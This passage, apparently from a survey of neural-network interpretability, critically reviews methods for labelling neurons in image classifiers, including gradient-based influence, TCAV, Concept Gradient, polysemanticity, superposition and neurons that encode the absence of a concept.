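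*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) applies the empty-meadow test to ImageNet. It collects images that show an accompanying feature but no part of the class object, and four ImageNet classifiers still assign these images to the class. This is direct evidence that the feature is sufficient for the prediction. However, the features come from weighted combinations of neurons, so the test doesn't establish the role of any single neuron.

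### Core and spurious neurons

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) distinguishes core attributes, which are always part of the object, from spurious ones, which often occur with it but are not part of it. In the sheep classifier, wool is core and grass is spurious. People judge whether individual neurons in the last hidden layer are core or spurious by looking at images in which a heatmap marks the pixels that activate the neuron.

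*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) notes that each logit is a linear function of the neurons in this layer, so a neuron's gradient for the logit is the same on every image. The premises about the gradient therefore hold, at least for logits, and whether the role is correct depends almost entirely on whether the neuron's label is correct.

Human labels are not always consistent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* examines earlier annotations for the class "groom", in which five people labeled neurons by majority vote. They labeled three of the first four neurons spurious and the other core, although the images and heatmaps for all four were much alike. Three of the votes were 3 to 2 and the other was 4 to 1.

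A measurement can replace part of this judgement. *DiG-IN* (2023) generates images that strongly activate a neuron while trying to preserve the class object. It then outlines the object and computes a heatmap of the neuron's activation. The share of the heatmap outside the outline is close to 0 if the neuron responds to the object and close to 1 if it responds to the background. Four core neurons had clearly lower values than four spurious ones. The measured background share is somewhat too high, because the generator has to preserve the object and so adds new patterns around it. For the sheep classifier, this test would rule out the label "sheep" without anyone having to think of grass first, but it wouldn't provide the correct name.

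A spurious neuron isn't necessarily harmful. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) selects the five most important of 2,048 neurons for each class and compares their activations on correctly and incorrectly classified images. For some classes, spurious neurons are highly active on the misclassified images. For others, the core neurons are too active on the misclassified images, and the spurious neurons compensate by responding more strongly to images that do belong to the class. Removing every background detector could therefore introduce new errors.

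### Influence-directed explanations

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, use gradients to choose the neurons and then look at images to interpret them. They define a neuron's influence as its average gradient over a distribution of images:

influence of neuron j = ∫ (∂g/∂a_j) × P(x) dx

Here g is the part of the network after the neuron's layer, a_j is the neuron's activation, and P(x) is the probability of image x. The researcher chooses the output, which can be the score of one class or the difference between the scores of two. The researcher also chooses the distribution, which can be a single image, all images of a class or the whole dataset. Influence is the ordinary gradient when the distribution is a single image. When it is all images of one class, influence is the class average that Lo and colleagues used, except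 that it keeps the sign.

Leino and colleagues derive this definition from axioms. Three of them determine the measure for a network's inputs:

- Linear agreement: in a linear model, an input's influence equals its coefficient.
- Distributional marginality: if two models have the same derivative with respect to an input on all images that the distribution can produce, the input has the same influence in both.
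- Distribution linearity: the influence over a mixture of distributions is the corresponding mixture of the influences.

Only the average gradient satisfies these axioms. If the derivative on a single image is 3, a linear model with a coefficient of 3 has the same derivative there, so by marginality the input has the same influence in both models. By linear agreement, that influence is 3. Any distribution is a mixture of single images, so the influence over it is the average of the derivatives on those images.

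Two more axioms extend the result to hidden neurons. One requires that a neuron's influence not depend on where the researcher cuts the network, as long as the neuron's activation and its effect on the output stay the same. The other requires that a hidden neuron that exactly reproduces an input have the same influence as that input.

However, the linear agreement axiom assigns an influence of 2 to an input with a coefficient of 2, even if that input is always zero. The axioms therefore justify the average gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but not of contribution. Leino and colleagues accept this distinction and expect each measure to suit different purposes.

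Marginality is meant to keep the measure from depending on how the network behaves on unrealistic images, but it can also exclude realistic ones. In the sheep example, if the distribution contains only sheep on grass, two networks with equal gradients on those photographs give the neuron equal influence, even if only one of the networks recognises sheep in barns.

The paper's clearest example uses the conv4_1 layer of VGG-16. For a photograph of a sports car, Leino and colleagues first ranked the layer's channels by their influence on the probability of "sports car" and mapped the top two back to pixels, which showed a wheel and the side of the car. They then ranked the channels by their influence on the difference between "sports car" and "convertible". The top channel's pixels now showed the car's hard roof, which one would expect to separate the two classes. In most of a larger set of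 sports car images, the most influential channel for this comparison highlighted the top of the car.

This shows well why the choice of output matters, since wheels support both classes. The gradients and the highlighted pixels come from the same photographs, which helps to connect the neuron's activation with its use. But the evidence for a "roof" neuron is incomplete, because nobody measured whether the neuron responds more strongly to roofs than to other things. It might respond to smooth curved surfaces or to the boundary between car and sky. Convertibles with their roofs closed, or roofs of buildings, would be useful tests.

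### Experts built from a few units

Leino and colleagues also tested whether influential units are enough to recognise a class. They used the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units. For each of five randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they kept the units with the largest positive and the largest negative influence and set the others to zero. They used the reduced network, which they called an expert, as a yes-or-no classifier for that class. For comparison, they built other experts from the units with the highest average activation.

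Recall is the share of a class's images that a classifier recognises:

| Class | Full network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Comparing recall is informative here only because precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 1.0 throughout; a classifier that always predicted "chainsaw" would also have perfect recall. The best influence-based experts used less than a quarter of the units, and an expert with as few as 1 per cent (about 41 units) could match the full network. Activation-based experts needed at least half the units to match it, and with about 1 per cent they recognised nothing.

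The recall figures are probably optimistic, because Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of positive and negative units and reported the one with the best recall. They tuned the activation-based experts for recall too, so the difference between the two methods is more trustworthy than the individual values. Part of that difference may still come from the signs of the gradients, which let the influence-based method choose units that count against the class as well as units that support it. Part of the gain over the full network may occur simply because removing units that support other classes makes the network more likely to predict the remaining class.

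The experts also consist of fully connected units, so they don't show that a few convolutional channels would be enough, and they don't involve concepts. They do support using class averages. In a related test on the same layer, switching off units in order of their average influence on the class reduced the class score almost as fast as using a separate order for each image. Averaging the order across a class worked poorly for pixels, because an object's parts appear in different places in different photographs.

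### Naming neurons after the classes that use them

*Choose Your Neuron* uses gradients for a different purpose, called zero-shot learning, which is recognising classes from descriptions without any photographs of them. A description is a list of attributes, such as "has black wings". The method, Neuron Importance-Aware Weight Transfer, has three steps:

1. For each training image, compute the mean gradient of every channel in a layer for the image's class.
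2. Train a linear map that predicts these gradients from the attributes of the class.
3. For a new class, predict the gradients from its attributes, and adjust the weights of a new output until its actual gradients match.

The second step assumes that a class's gradients are similar from image to image. The researchers checked this on 10,000 images from Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the average rank correlation between the gradients of two images was 0.817 within a class and 0.076 across classes. This is much stronger evidence than the nine photographs Lo and colleagues inspected. The researchers suggest that images of the same class often activate the same ReLUs, and two images that activate exactly the same ReLUs have identical gradients.

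Consistent gradients don't necessarily reflect a consistent concept, though. Gradients for images of the same class were computed from the same logit, and those for different classes from different logits, so the contrast may come mostly from the weights that lead to each logit rather than from the contents of the images. The researchers found the gradients only weakly related to image features, and could compute them for a new class using random ImageNet photographs. Such gradients can hardly show which concept is driving the activation.

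The linear map was only moderately accurate. For classes left out of its training, the predicted gradients had rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with the real ones. Given the correlation of 0.817, variation between images of a class can't be the main reason for the errors. The resulting classifiers still did well for the time, scoring 48.1 per cent on AWA2 on a measure that balances accuracy on new and familiar classes. But this doesn't validate the map in detail, because accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers trained output weights to match known gradients and added noise about ten times as large as the gradients.

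To name neurons, they trained a linear map in the opposite direction, from gradients to attributes. They fed it an artificial gradient vector with a 1 for the chosen neuron and 0 for all the others, and named the neuron after the attribute with the highest score. Because the map is linear, this is the same as choosing the attribute to which the neuron has the largest weight.

The method does not use the neuron's activations for this. It names a neuron "black wings" if the classes that rely on the neuron tend to have black wings, whether or not black wings activate it. It thus infers what a neuron detects from which classes rely on it. The artificial vector is also unlike any real gradient vector, which has many nonzero entries.

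It is doubtful that class-level attributes can be used to name a neuron at all. AWA2 has 85 attributes, and the researchers trained the network on 40 of the animals. All images of the same animal share one attribute list, so the map from attributes to gradients is fitted to at most 40 different inputs, or 35 after the researchers set five classes aside. The map has 85 weights for each neuron, and at least 50 independent combinations of them have no effect on any training example, so the data can't determine them. Even all 200 species in the other dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, are too few for its 312 attributes.

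A related problem is that the map from gradients to attributes cannot distinguish two attributes that occur in exactly the same training classes. If wool and hooves always occur together, for example, they have identical values on every training image, and more images from those classes won't help. In the sheep example, "woolly" and "lives on grass" would be interchangeable names for the grass neuron. Some AWA2 attributes, such as "smart" and "domestic", are not visible in images.

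With class-level attributes, a neuron's name is at best a hypothesis about what the classes that use it have in common. Annotations of individual images would help, because they could record that one sheep stands on grass and another in a barn. The researchers tested neuron names only by showing examples whose activation maps fit the names. They report that their textual explanations on the bird dataset recovered 83.9 per cent of the correct attributes. However, a mapping from gradients to attributes could achieve this by identifying the species from the whole gradient vector and listing its attributes, even if no single neuron corresponded to any of them.

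### Using gradients to choose image regions

Other methods use gradients to choose which part of an image to examine, and activations to decide which neurons matter there. *HINT*, by Wang, Lee and Qi, takes its concepts from WordNet, which arranges words in a hierarchy, so that a husky is also a canine, a mammal and an animal. For each concept, the method computes the gradients of the concept's score at a hidden layer and combines them across channels to find the positions with the largest gradients. It then trains a linear classifier on the activations at these positions to distinguish the concept from other concepts and background. Each neuron gets a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the neuron's effect on the classifier over many random groups of other neurons.

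In the last layers of VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the training labels named only specific classes. Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car". The bird classifier also responded to the wheels of cars, which a person who saw only the label "bird" would not have expected.

Wang and colleagues checked the associations by training classifiers on the selected neurons and using them to locate objects. Twenty neurons chosen by Shapley value worked better than 20 chosen by the classifiers' weights or at random. This is good evidence that the neurons carry information about the concept, but it doesn't show how the original network uses them, because the Shapley values describe the new classifiers. The Shapley values are also averages of absolute differences, so they don't indicate whether a neuron counts for or against the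 concept.

HINT would probably mislabel the grass neuron. The sheep logit depends on the grass, so the large gradients could fall on the grass as well as on the sheep. HINT would then give those positions to the classifier as examples of "sheep", and the grass neuron would help the classifier recognise them. HINT could not use the label "grass" unless it was one of the network's classes or a broader category, because the hierarchy contains nothing below those classes. The class gradient shows where the evidence for a class is, which may not be where the object is. For this reason, *CE-FAM* (2025), which adapts Grad-CAM to locate concepts, replaces the gradients of the class score with other weights.

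*Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, by Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, uses no concept labels. Its method uses Grad-CAM to find the image patches that matter most for the predicted class, and lists the ten most active filters in each patch. It then searches these lists for sets of filters that recur in at least half of a class's patches, and turns them into rules such as "filters 92, 274 and 288 → Siberian husky". People can look at the patches behind a rule to see what they have in common.

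Some rules apply to several classes. In a ResNet-50, filters 1583 and 1634 recurred for Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs, which look alike. Another pair of filters responded to artichokes, pineapples, sea anemones and bees.

Meynen and colleagues set the filters assigned to each class to zero, about ten per class on average. VGG-16's mean accuracy on the affected classes fell from 71.6 to 45.7 per cent, while removing ten random filters lowered it by only 0.2 points. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 76.1 to 68.6 per cent. An earlier method they tested for comparison lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 50.5 per cent by removing only 5.4 filters on average, so it may have been better at finding the most important filters.

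The experiment shows that the filters matter as a group, but not that each one supports the class, because Grad-CAM adds up the weighted maps of all channels. A patch can be important because of one filter, while another filter that is equally active there has a negative gradient. Checking each filter's own gradient in the patch would show whether that filter supports the class.

### Concept vectors and the class gradient

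*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which starts with a concept rather than a neuron, unlike the methods so far. A user collects images of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations for stripes.

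The sensitivity of class c to the concept on an image is the directional derivative, or the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along v:

S = gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations · v

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images on which S is positive. To avoid relying on meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors for each concept, using different random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

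A class gradient is the special case of S in which v is 1 for a single unit and 0 for all others. A convolutional neuron has one activation at each of N positions, so a vector of length 1 that weights them equally is 1/√N at each. S is then the sum of the neuron's gradients divided by √N, or √N times their mean. The TCAV score for a neuron is therefore the share of class images on which its mean gradient is positive, which directly tests the second premise.

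This share can be high even when the average gradient is negative. If the gradient is 0.01 on nine images and −5 on the tenth, the TCAV score is 0.9 but the average gradient is −0.49. In the last hidden layer, where the gradient is a fixed weight, a neuron with a nonzero weight always has a TCAV score of 0 or 1.

Kim and colleagues found that the red concept was important for fire engines and the striped concept for zebras. For "dumbbell", a vector learned from only 30 images of arms had the highest score. This resembles the grass example, since photographs of dumbbells often include the arms that hold them. Kim and colleagues also tested the method on networks trained with planted captions.

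Starting from a concept makes it easier to separate grass from sheep, because a user can define grass with pictures of meadows without sheep. But the vector also captures anything else that distinguishes the examples from the random images. If most of the random images were taken indoors, the grass vector might partly represent daylight. When Kim and colleagues used a vector learned from pictures of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest.

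### The Concept Gradient objection

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Concept Gradient* that the right quantity to compute is dy/dc, how much the class score y changes when the concept c changes. TCAV instead multiplies the gradient of the score by a direction of fixed length, and the result depends on how the layer scales its activations.

They give an example in which the true relation is y = 0.1 × c0 + c1, so c1 has ten times the effect of c0. A hidden layer stores these concepts as h0 = c0 ÷ 100 and h1 = c1. In terms of this layer, y = 10 × h0 + h1, so the gradient of y is (10, 1). The gradients of c0 and c1 are (100, 0) and (0, 1), respectively.

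| Concept | True effect on y | Inner product ÷ length (TCAV) | Inner product ÷ length squared (Concept Gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| c1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

TCAV reverses the order of the concepts, whereas dividing by the squared length of the concept's gradient recovers the true effects. This is the formula for Concept Gradient with a single concept:

Concept Gradient = (gradient of y · gradient of c) ÷ (length of the gradient of c)²

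It corresponds to the smallest change in the activations that changes the concept by one unit. Real images may not change this way. For example, adding grass to a photograph may also alter activations unrelated to the measured concept.

Plain class gradients have the same weakness. In a ReLU network, one can divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100. This leaves the network's output the same for every image, but makes the neuron's activation 100 times smaller and its class gradient 100 times larger. A ranking of neurons by gradient can therefore reflect only their scales, whereas the product of activation and gradient is unaffected. Bai and colleagues concede that such extreme differences in scale probably rarely occur in trained networks, and found that the choice of normalisation made almost no difference.

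Their other objection matters more in practice. TCAV represents a concept by a single direction, but many concepts are not linear functions of any layer's activations. Concept Gradient instead fine-tunes a copy of the network to predict the concept, and uses the copy's gradient on each image as the direction for that image. The same concern applies to a single neuron with a good selectivity score, because its activation may follow the concept closely in some images and hardly at all in others.

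Using photographs of birds, Bai and colleagues ranked 112 attributes by importance and measured what share of the attributes a bird had was among the top 30. For Inception v3, this share was 98 per cent with Concept Gradient and 73 per cent with TCAV, and the results for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were similar. However, a method that only detected attributes, without examining how the classifier used them, could also do very well. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how much the network relies on each attribute.

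The sign of a concept's effect can also depend on whether related concepts are treated separately or together. Bai and colleagues consider y = x0 + x1 with the concepts c0 = x0 and c1 = x0 + 0.1 × x1. Treated separately, both concepts have positive effects. Treated together, they give y = −9 × c0 + 10 × c1, so c0 appears to have a strong negative effect. Both results are mathematically correct, but the negative one describes what happens when c0 rises while c1 stays fixed, which requires x1 to fall by ten times as much as x0 rises. On the bird photographs, treating all concepts together reduced the share of correct attributes to 31 per cent among the top 30. For grass and sheep, the sign of a concept's role may likewise depend on whether the researcher lets the other concept vary with it.

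## The assumption that each neuron stands for one concept

The label "wheel" implies more than that wheels activate a neuron. Stated exactly for a concept K, the assumption has three parts:

- One concept per neuron: only K activates the neuron strongly.
- One neuron per concept: the neuron's activation is enough to tell whether an image contains K, without help from other neurons in the layer.
- Activation signals presence: adding K to an image raises the activation, and adding other things doesn't lower it.

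Real neurons meet these conditions to varying degrees, and a neuron can meet one of them while failing another.

### Several concepts in one neuron

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, such as parts of cars and the paws of cats. A neuron that responds to many classes is not polysemantic if one label accurately covers what it responds to. For example, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, show a neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that is active on sheep, horses and cows, and the label "torso of a farm animal" covers all three.

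One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. But this argument applies only if the layer represents all the features, and a network could leave some out.

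In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them using a ReLU. When the features were usually all active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with directions forming a regular pentagon.

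Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If a single feature is active at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, reading along either neighbour gives 0.31, and reading along either of the other two gives −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31. Features would interfere with one another if several were active at once, so the arrangement works well only if that is rare. Each of the two numbers depends on at least four of the five features, no matter how the pentagon is rotated.

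The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer of 512 neurons has room for far more than 512 features. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, treating superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. A layer with few features could also have polysemantic neurons if the features' directions lie at an angle to the neurons' axes.

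### How a class average mixes two roles

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that neuron 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 contributes to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a neuron affects a class average.

Neuron P responds equally to digits and to cauliflower florets, neuron Q only to digits, and neuron R only to florets. P has a weight of 2 to both the clock logit and the cauliflower logit. Q has a weight of 1 to the clock logit and −2 to the cauliflower logit, and R has the reverse.

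| Image | P | Q | R | Clock logit | Cauliflower logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital clock | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Cauliflower | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The network separates the classes perfectly, and P's average gradient is 2 for each class. P supports "digital clock" because it responds to digits, and "cauliflower" because it responds to florets. If the probing images contain many clocks and few vegetables, P may get the label "digits". Combining this label with the gradients suggests that the network uses digits as evidence for cauliflowers. In fact, adding digits to a photograph raises the cauliflower logit by 8 through P and lowers it by 8 through Q.

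In earlier layers, where the gradient depends on the image, the average gradient for a single class can also mix two roles of a neuron. Suppose that in three quarters of a scene classifier's "kitchen" photographs, an oven clock activates a neuron and the neuron's gradient is 3. In the other quarter, a cauliflower activates it and the gradient is −1. The average is 2, so a researcher who had labelled the neuron "cauliflower" would conclude that cauliflowers support "kitchen", when in these photographs they count against it. The researcher could avoid this error by grouping the photographs by what activates the neuron and averaging the gradient within each group.

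### Splitting a polysemantic neuron

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, sort a neuron's images automatically:

1. Find the 100 images with the highest average activation of the neuron.
2. Describe each image by the average activations of all neurons in the layer, and group images with similar descriptions. A distance threshold determines the number of groups.
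3. Discard outliers and any group with fewer than five images.
4. Average the descriptions within each remaining group and scale the result to a length of 1.

The result is one concept vector per group. Like a TCAV vector, each is a direction that combines many neurons, but finding it doesn't require collecting examples of the concept first.

The researchers applied the method to a layer of 2,048 neurons near the output of Inception V3, using 130 images from each ImageNet class. Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a vector for each. Three other images with a net-like pattern formed a group too small to keep. Neuron 16 responded to many kinds of elliptical objects, which formed a single group. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes, and the method separated scuba divers from the rest, but a higher threshold merged the two groups. The number of concepts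 in a neuron therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides them.

Most of the neurons analysed in this layer showed some polysemanticity. In a test of the vectors, eight people looked for an intruder among images from one vector, and all of them found it every time. Participants also agreed with 97 per cent of the proposed labels. The results are encouraging, but the test was small and used only the first eight neurons.

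O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images in a group align much better with the group's vector than with the neuron's own axis. This is weak evidence, because the vector is the average of those images, and no other vector of the same length could give them a higher average projection. The method can also miss a concept whose images activate the neuron too weakly to reach the top 100.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues look at the preceding layer instead. They start with neurons that matter to at least two classes. A neuron matters to a class if it accounts for more than 3 per cent of the layer's total activation times gradient on more than three quarters of the class's training images. Such a neuron might detect something the classes share, like fur in two dog breeds. If so, roughly the same neurons in the preceding layer should activate it for images of both classes.

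To test this, the researchers average the contribution of each earlier neuron over the images of each of the two classes, which gives one list of contributions per class. They call the neuron being tested polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two lists is below 0.5. Neuron 1660 scored 0.47, just below the cut-off. The researchers chose the cut-off by hand, but almost all the class pairs below it were far apart in WordNet.

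They then replace the neuron with two copies and remove from each copy the connections that mainly serve the other class. A third copy, which the network subtracts, corrects for the connections that the first two both keep, so the network's output doesn't change. On new images of the first class, the first copy averaged 114 per cent of the original neuron's activation and the second averaged −9 per cent. On images of the second class, the first averaged −21 per cent and the second 125 per cent. The method relies on class labels, so it couldn't separate the oven clocks from the cauliflowers within "kitchen".

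*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use class labels. It finds the image positions that activate a neuron most strongly and computes how much each earlier neuron contributed there. It then groups positions with similar contributions, creates one subunit per group, and divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 1 from a digit detector, 2 from a floret detector and 0.5 from an edge detector. The digit subunit would get 1, 0 and 0.25, and the floret subunit would get 0, 2 and 0.25. If the detectors output 4, 0 and 2 on a clock, the subunits output 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original neuron's 5.

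Because the network adds the subunits together, they all have the same class gradient on any one image. For example, two subunits can both have a gradient of 2 but contribute 9 and 1 to the class score. Gradients alone therefore can't separate the roles of a polysemantic neuron. One also has to know which concept produced the activation.

### One concept across many neurons

Fong and Vedaldi compared how well single neurons and combinations of neurons represent a concept. They used the Broden images and mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For segmentation, they turned each activation map into a mask with Network Dissection's threshold and found the neuron whose mask best matched the concept. They then learned a weight for every neuron in the layer and used the weighted sum of all the masks to predict where the concept was. For classification, they learned to predict from the average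 activations whether an image contained the concept.

The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single neuron on images not used for training.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| 5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

High percentages are expected because a combination can always give zero weight to every neuron but one. When the combination did worse, the concept usually had few training examples or covered less than 1 per cent of the image. The size of the improvement is more informative. For some colours, combinations were up to four times as good as single neurons. The improvement was about two- to fourfold across several networks trained with class labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without labels, for example by tracking objects in videos.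 This suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more neurons.

The researchers also varied the number of neurons in the combination. In the fifth layer, segmentation stopped improving at about 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed about 15 neurons for scenes and up to 50 for most other kinds of concept.

The fixed threshold probably explains part of the improvement in segmentation, because it keeps a single neuron's mask too small to cover a large concept that many masks can cover together. This may be why colours needed so many neurons. Classification avoids this problem, but the researchers chose the single neuron for it by its weight in the full combination rather than trying every neuron, so they may have missed a better one. The learned weights also belong to new classifiers, and the original network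 may use the neurons differently.

Even so, a concept that many neurons share is easy to overlook when ranking neurons one at a time. Suppose ten neurons respond to wheels with an activation of 2, and each has a weight of 0.3 to the car logit. A windscreen neuron also has an activation of 2 but a weight of 1. It tops any ranking by gradient or contribution, although it adds 2 to the logit and the wheel neurons add 6 together. To estimate how adding a concept to an image changes a class score, one has to sum over the whole layer:

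change in class score ≈ sum of (change in activation × class gradient) over all neurons

A single neuron can also have little or no activation when its concept is present. For "dog", the best neuron's mask did not overlap the dog in many images, often because no activation reached the threshold. Published examples tend not to show this, because they are usually the images that activate a neuron most.

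### Neurons that respond to absence

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse and colleagues define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can arise from a negative weight on a detector of the concept and a positive input from something else, such as another detector or the bias.

For example, a neuron's activation might be ReLU(coat − snout), where "coat" is the output of a detector for reddish coats and "snout" is the output of a detector for spaniel snouts. On an Irish setter, the detectors give 4 and 0, so the neuron's activation is 4. On a reddish spaniel, they give 4 and 3, so the activation is 1. The neuron's top images would all show reddish coats and no spaniel snouts. A person looking at them would call the neuron a coat detector, because nothing in the images shows that snouts lower its activation.

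Contributions have the same weakness. On the setter, the snout detector's activation times gradient is 0 × (−1) = 0. The gradient of −1 reveals the effect in this simple case because it doesn't depend on the detector being active. But a heatmap traced back to the pixels doesn't show the effect, since the inactive detector's own ReLU blocks the path. Selectivity scores computed after a ReLU also miss it, because a suppressed neuron and an unstimulated one both output zero.

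The paper proposes two changes. The first is to compute contributions for a class on images of other classes. On the spaniel, for instance, the snout detector contributes −3 to the neuron's activation. The second is to look at the images or patches that give the neuron its lowest value before the ReLU.

The researchers tested both on a tiny network that sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. Integrated gradients explained the output for "no green pixel" by highlighting the red and blue pixels, which occur in both classes. In an image with a green pixel, that pixel contributed negatively to the same output. The patches with the lowest activation also showed green. The learned weights confirmed that green suppresses this output.

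For ImageNet classifiers, the researchers took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in the last convolutional layer and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a corner of each. The table gives the average activation over all neurons.

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

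The least activating patches lowered the activation far more than random patches did, so covering a corner of the image can't explain the drop. The researchers also tried patches with concepts that Mu and Andreas's formulas exclude, such as the "blue" in "NOT blue". In VGG-19, these lowered the activation by only 0.02 more than random patches did. In those formulas, NOT means that the concept doesn't overlap with the neuron's mask, which isn't evidence that the concept suppresses the neuron.

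Least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 neurons in VGG-19's last convolutional layer and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50's. This result is limited because the researchers chose each neuron's patches from the whole validation set for their low values, and the patches need not have anything nameable in common. They do for some neurons, such as several in ResNet-50 that each support one dog breed or other animal and had their lowest values on similar animals. But the researchers picked three of eight patches by hand for each illustration. The full sets for two of the neurons showed several different things, so a neuron can also be polysemantic in what suppresses it.

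Suppressing a neuron does affect predictions, but much less than a first comparison suggests. For each correctly classified image, the researchers took the neuron that contributed most and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the border. The prediction changed in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. However, a patch that suppresses a setter neuron may show a spaniel, which is direct evidence for another class. When the researchers allowed the patches to lower activations but not to raise any, predictions changed in 8.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches.

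A correction that ignores the absence of a concept can leave a shortcut in place. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared beside every benign lesion and no malignant ones. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". The corrected network still recognised only 17 per cent of malignant lesions that had a patch, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising this as well raised the figure to 43 per cent. On photographs without patches, average accuracy rose from 77 to 81 per cent, matching that of a network trained without the shortcut.

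### Labels for activation ranges

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) proposes labelling ranges of a neuron's activation instead of the whole neuron. Each concept's range runs from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on examples of that concept, and τ is a number the researcher chooses. A neuron might then represent one concept at activations around 2 and another at activations around 5.

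The evidence comes entirely from language models (BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B). A neuron's activations for one concept were roughly normally distributed. In the neurons that responded most strongly to a concept, the distributions for different concepts often overlapped little. When Haider and colleagues tried to erase a concept by changing activations only within its range, they damaged other concepts up to 25 percentage points less than when they masked whole neurons.

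It isn't clear that this would work in convolutional networks. A ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so activations after it can't follow a normal distribution. Ranges also help only if the concepts activate the neuron to different degrees. Apples and sports scenes both appear among the strongest activations of neuron 35, and clocks and cauliflowers both activate neuron 1660 strongly, so ranges would probably not separate the concepts in either pair. La Rosa and colleagues apply a similar idea to image classifiers, using separate formulas for different activation ranges. These formulas describe what occurs in each range, but they don't show whether changing the activations in that range affects only one concept.

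### The case for single neurons

Elhage and colleagues argue that even if concepts are directions in activation space, the directions of single neurons are worth examining because the ReLU makes them special. In a layer with no ReLU, an engineer could rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes, so no direction would be more natural than another.

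With a ReLU this no longer works. If two neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The results differ because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The neurons therefore form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. They expect such a basis to encourage features to align with neurons but don't claim that it guarantees this. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 do match clear features, such as curves, and researchers have found similar neurons in different networks.

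Many neurons' labels also hold up when researchers test them on new images, including about a third to a half of those in the Concept Induction studies. But those tests mainly measured coverage, so the label "digital clock" could pass for neuron 1660 even if the neuron responded just as strongly to cauliflowers. Coherent top images aren't conclusive either. In an earlier experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, cited by Fong and Vedaldi, random combinations of neurons also had top images that looked alike.

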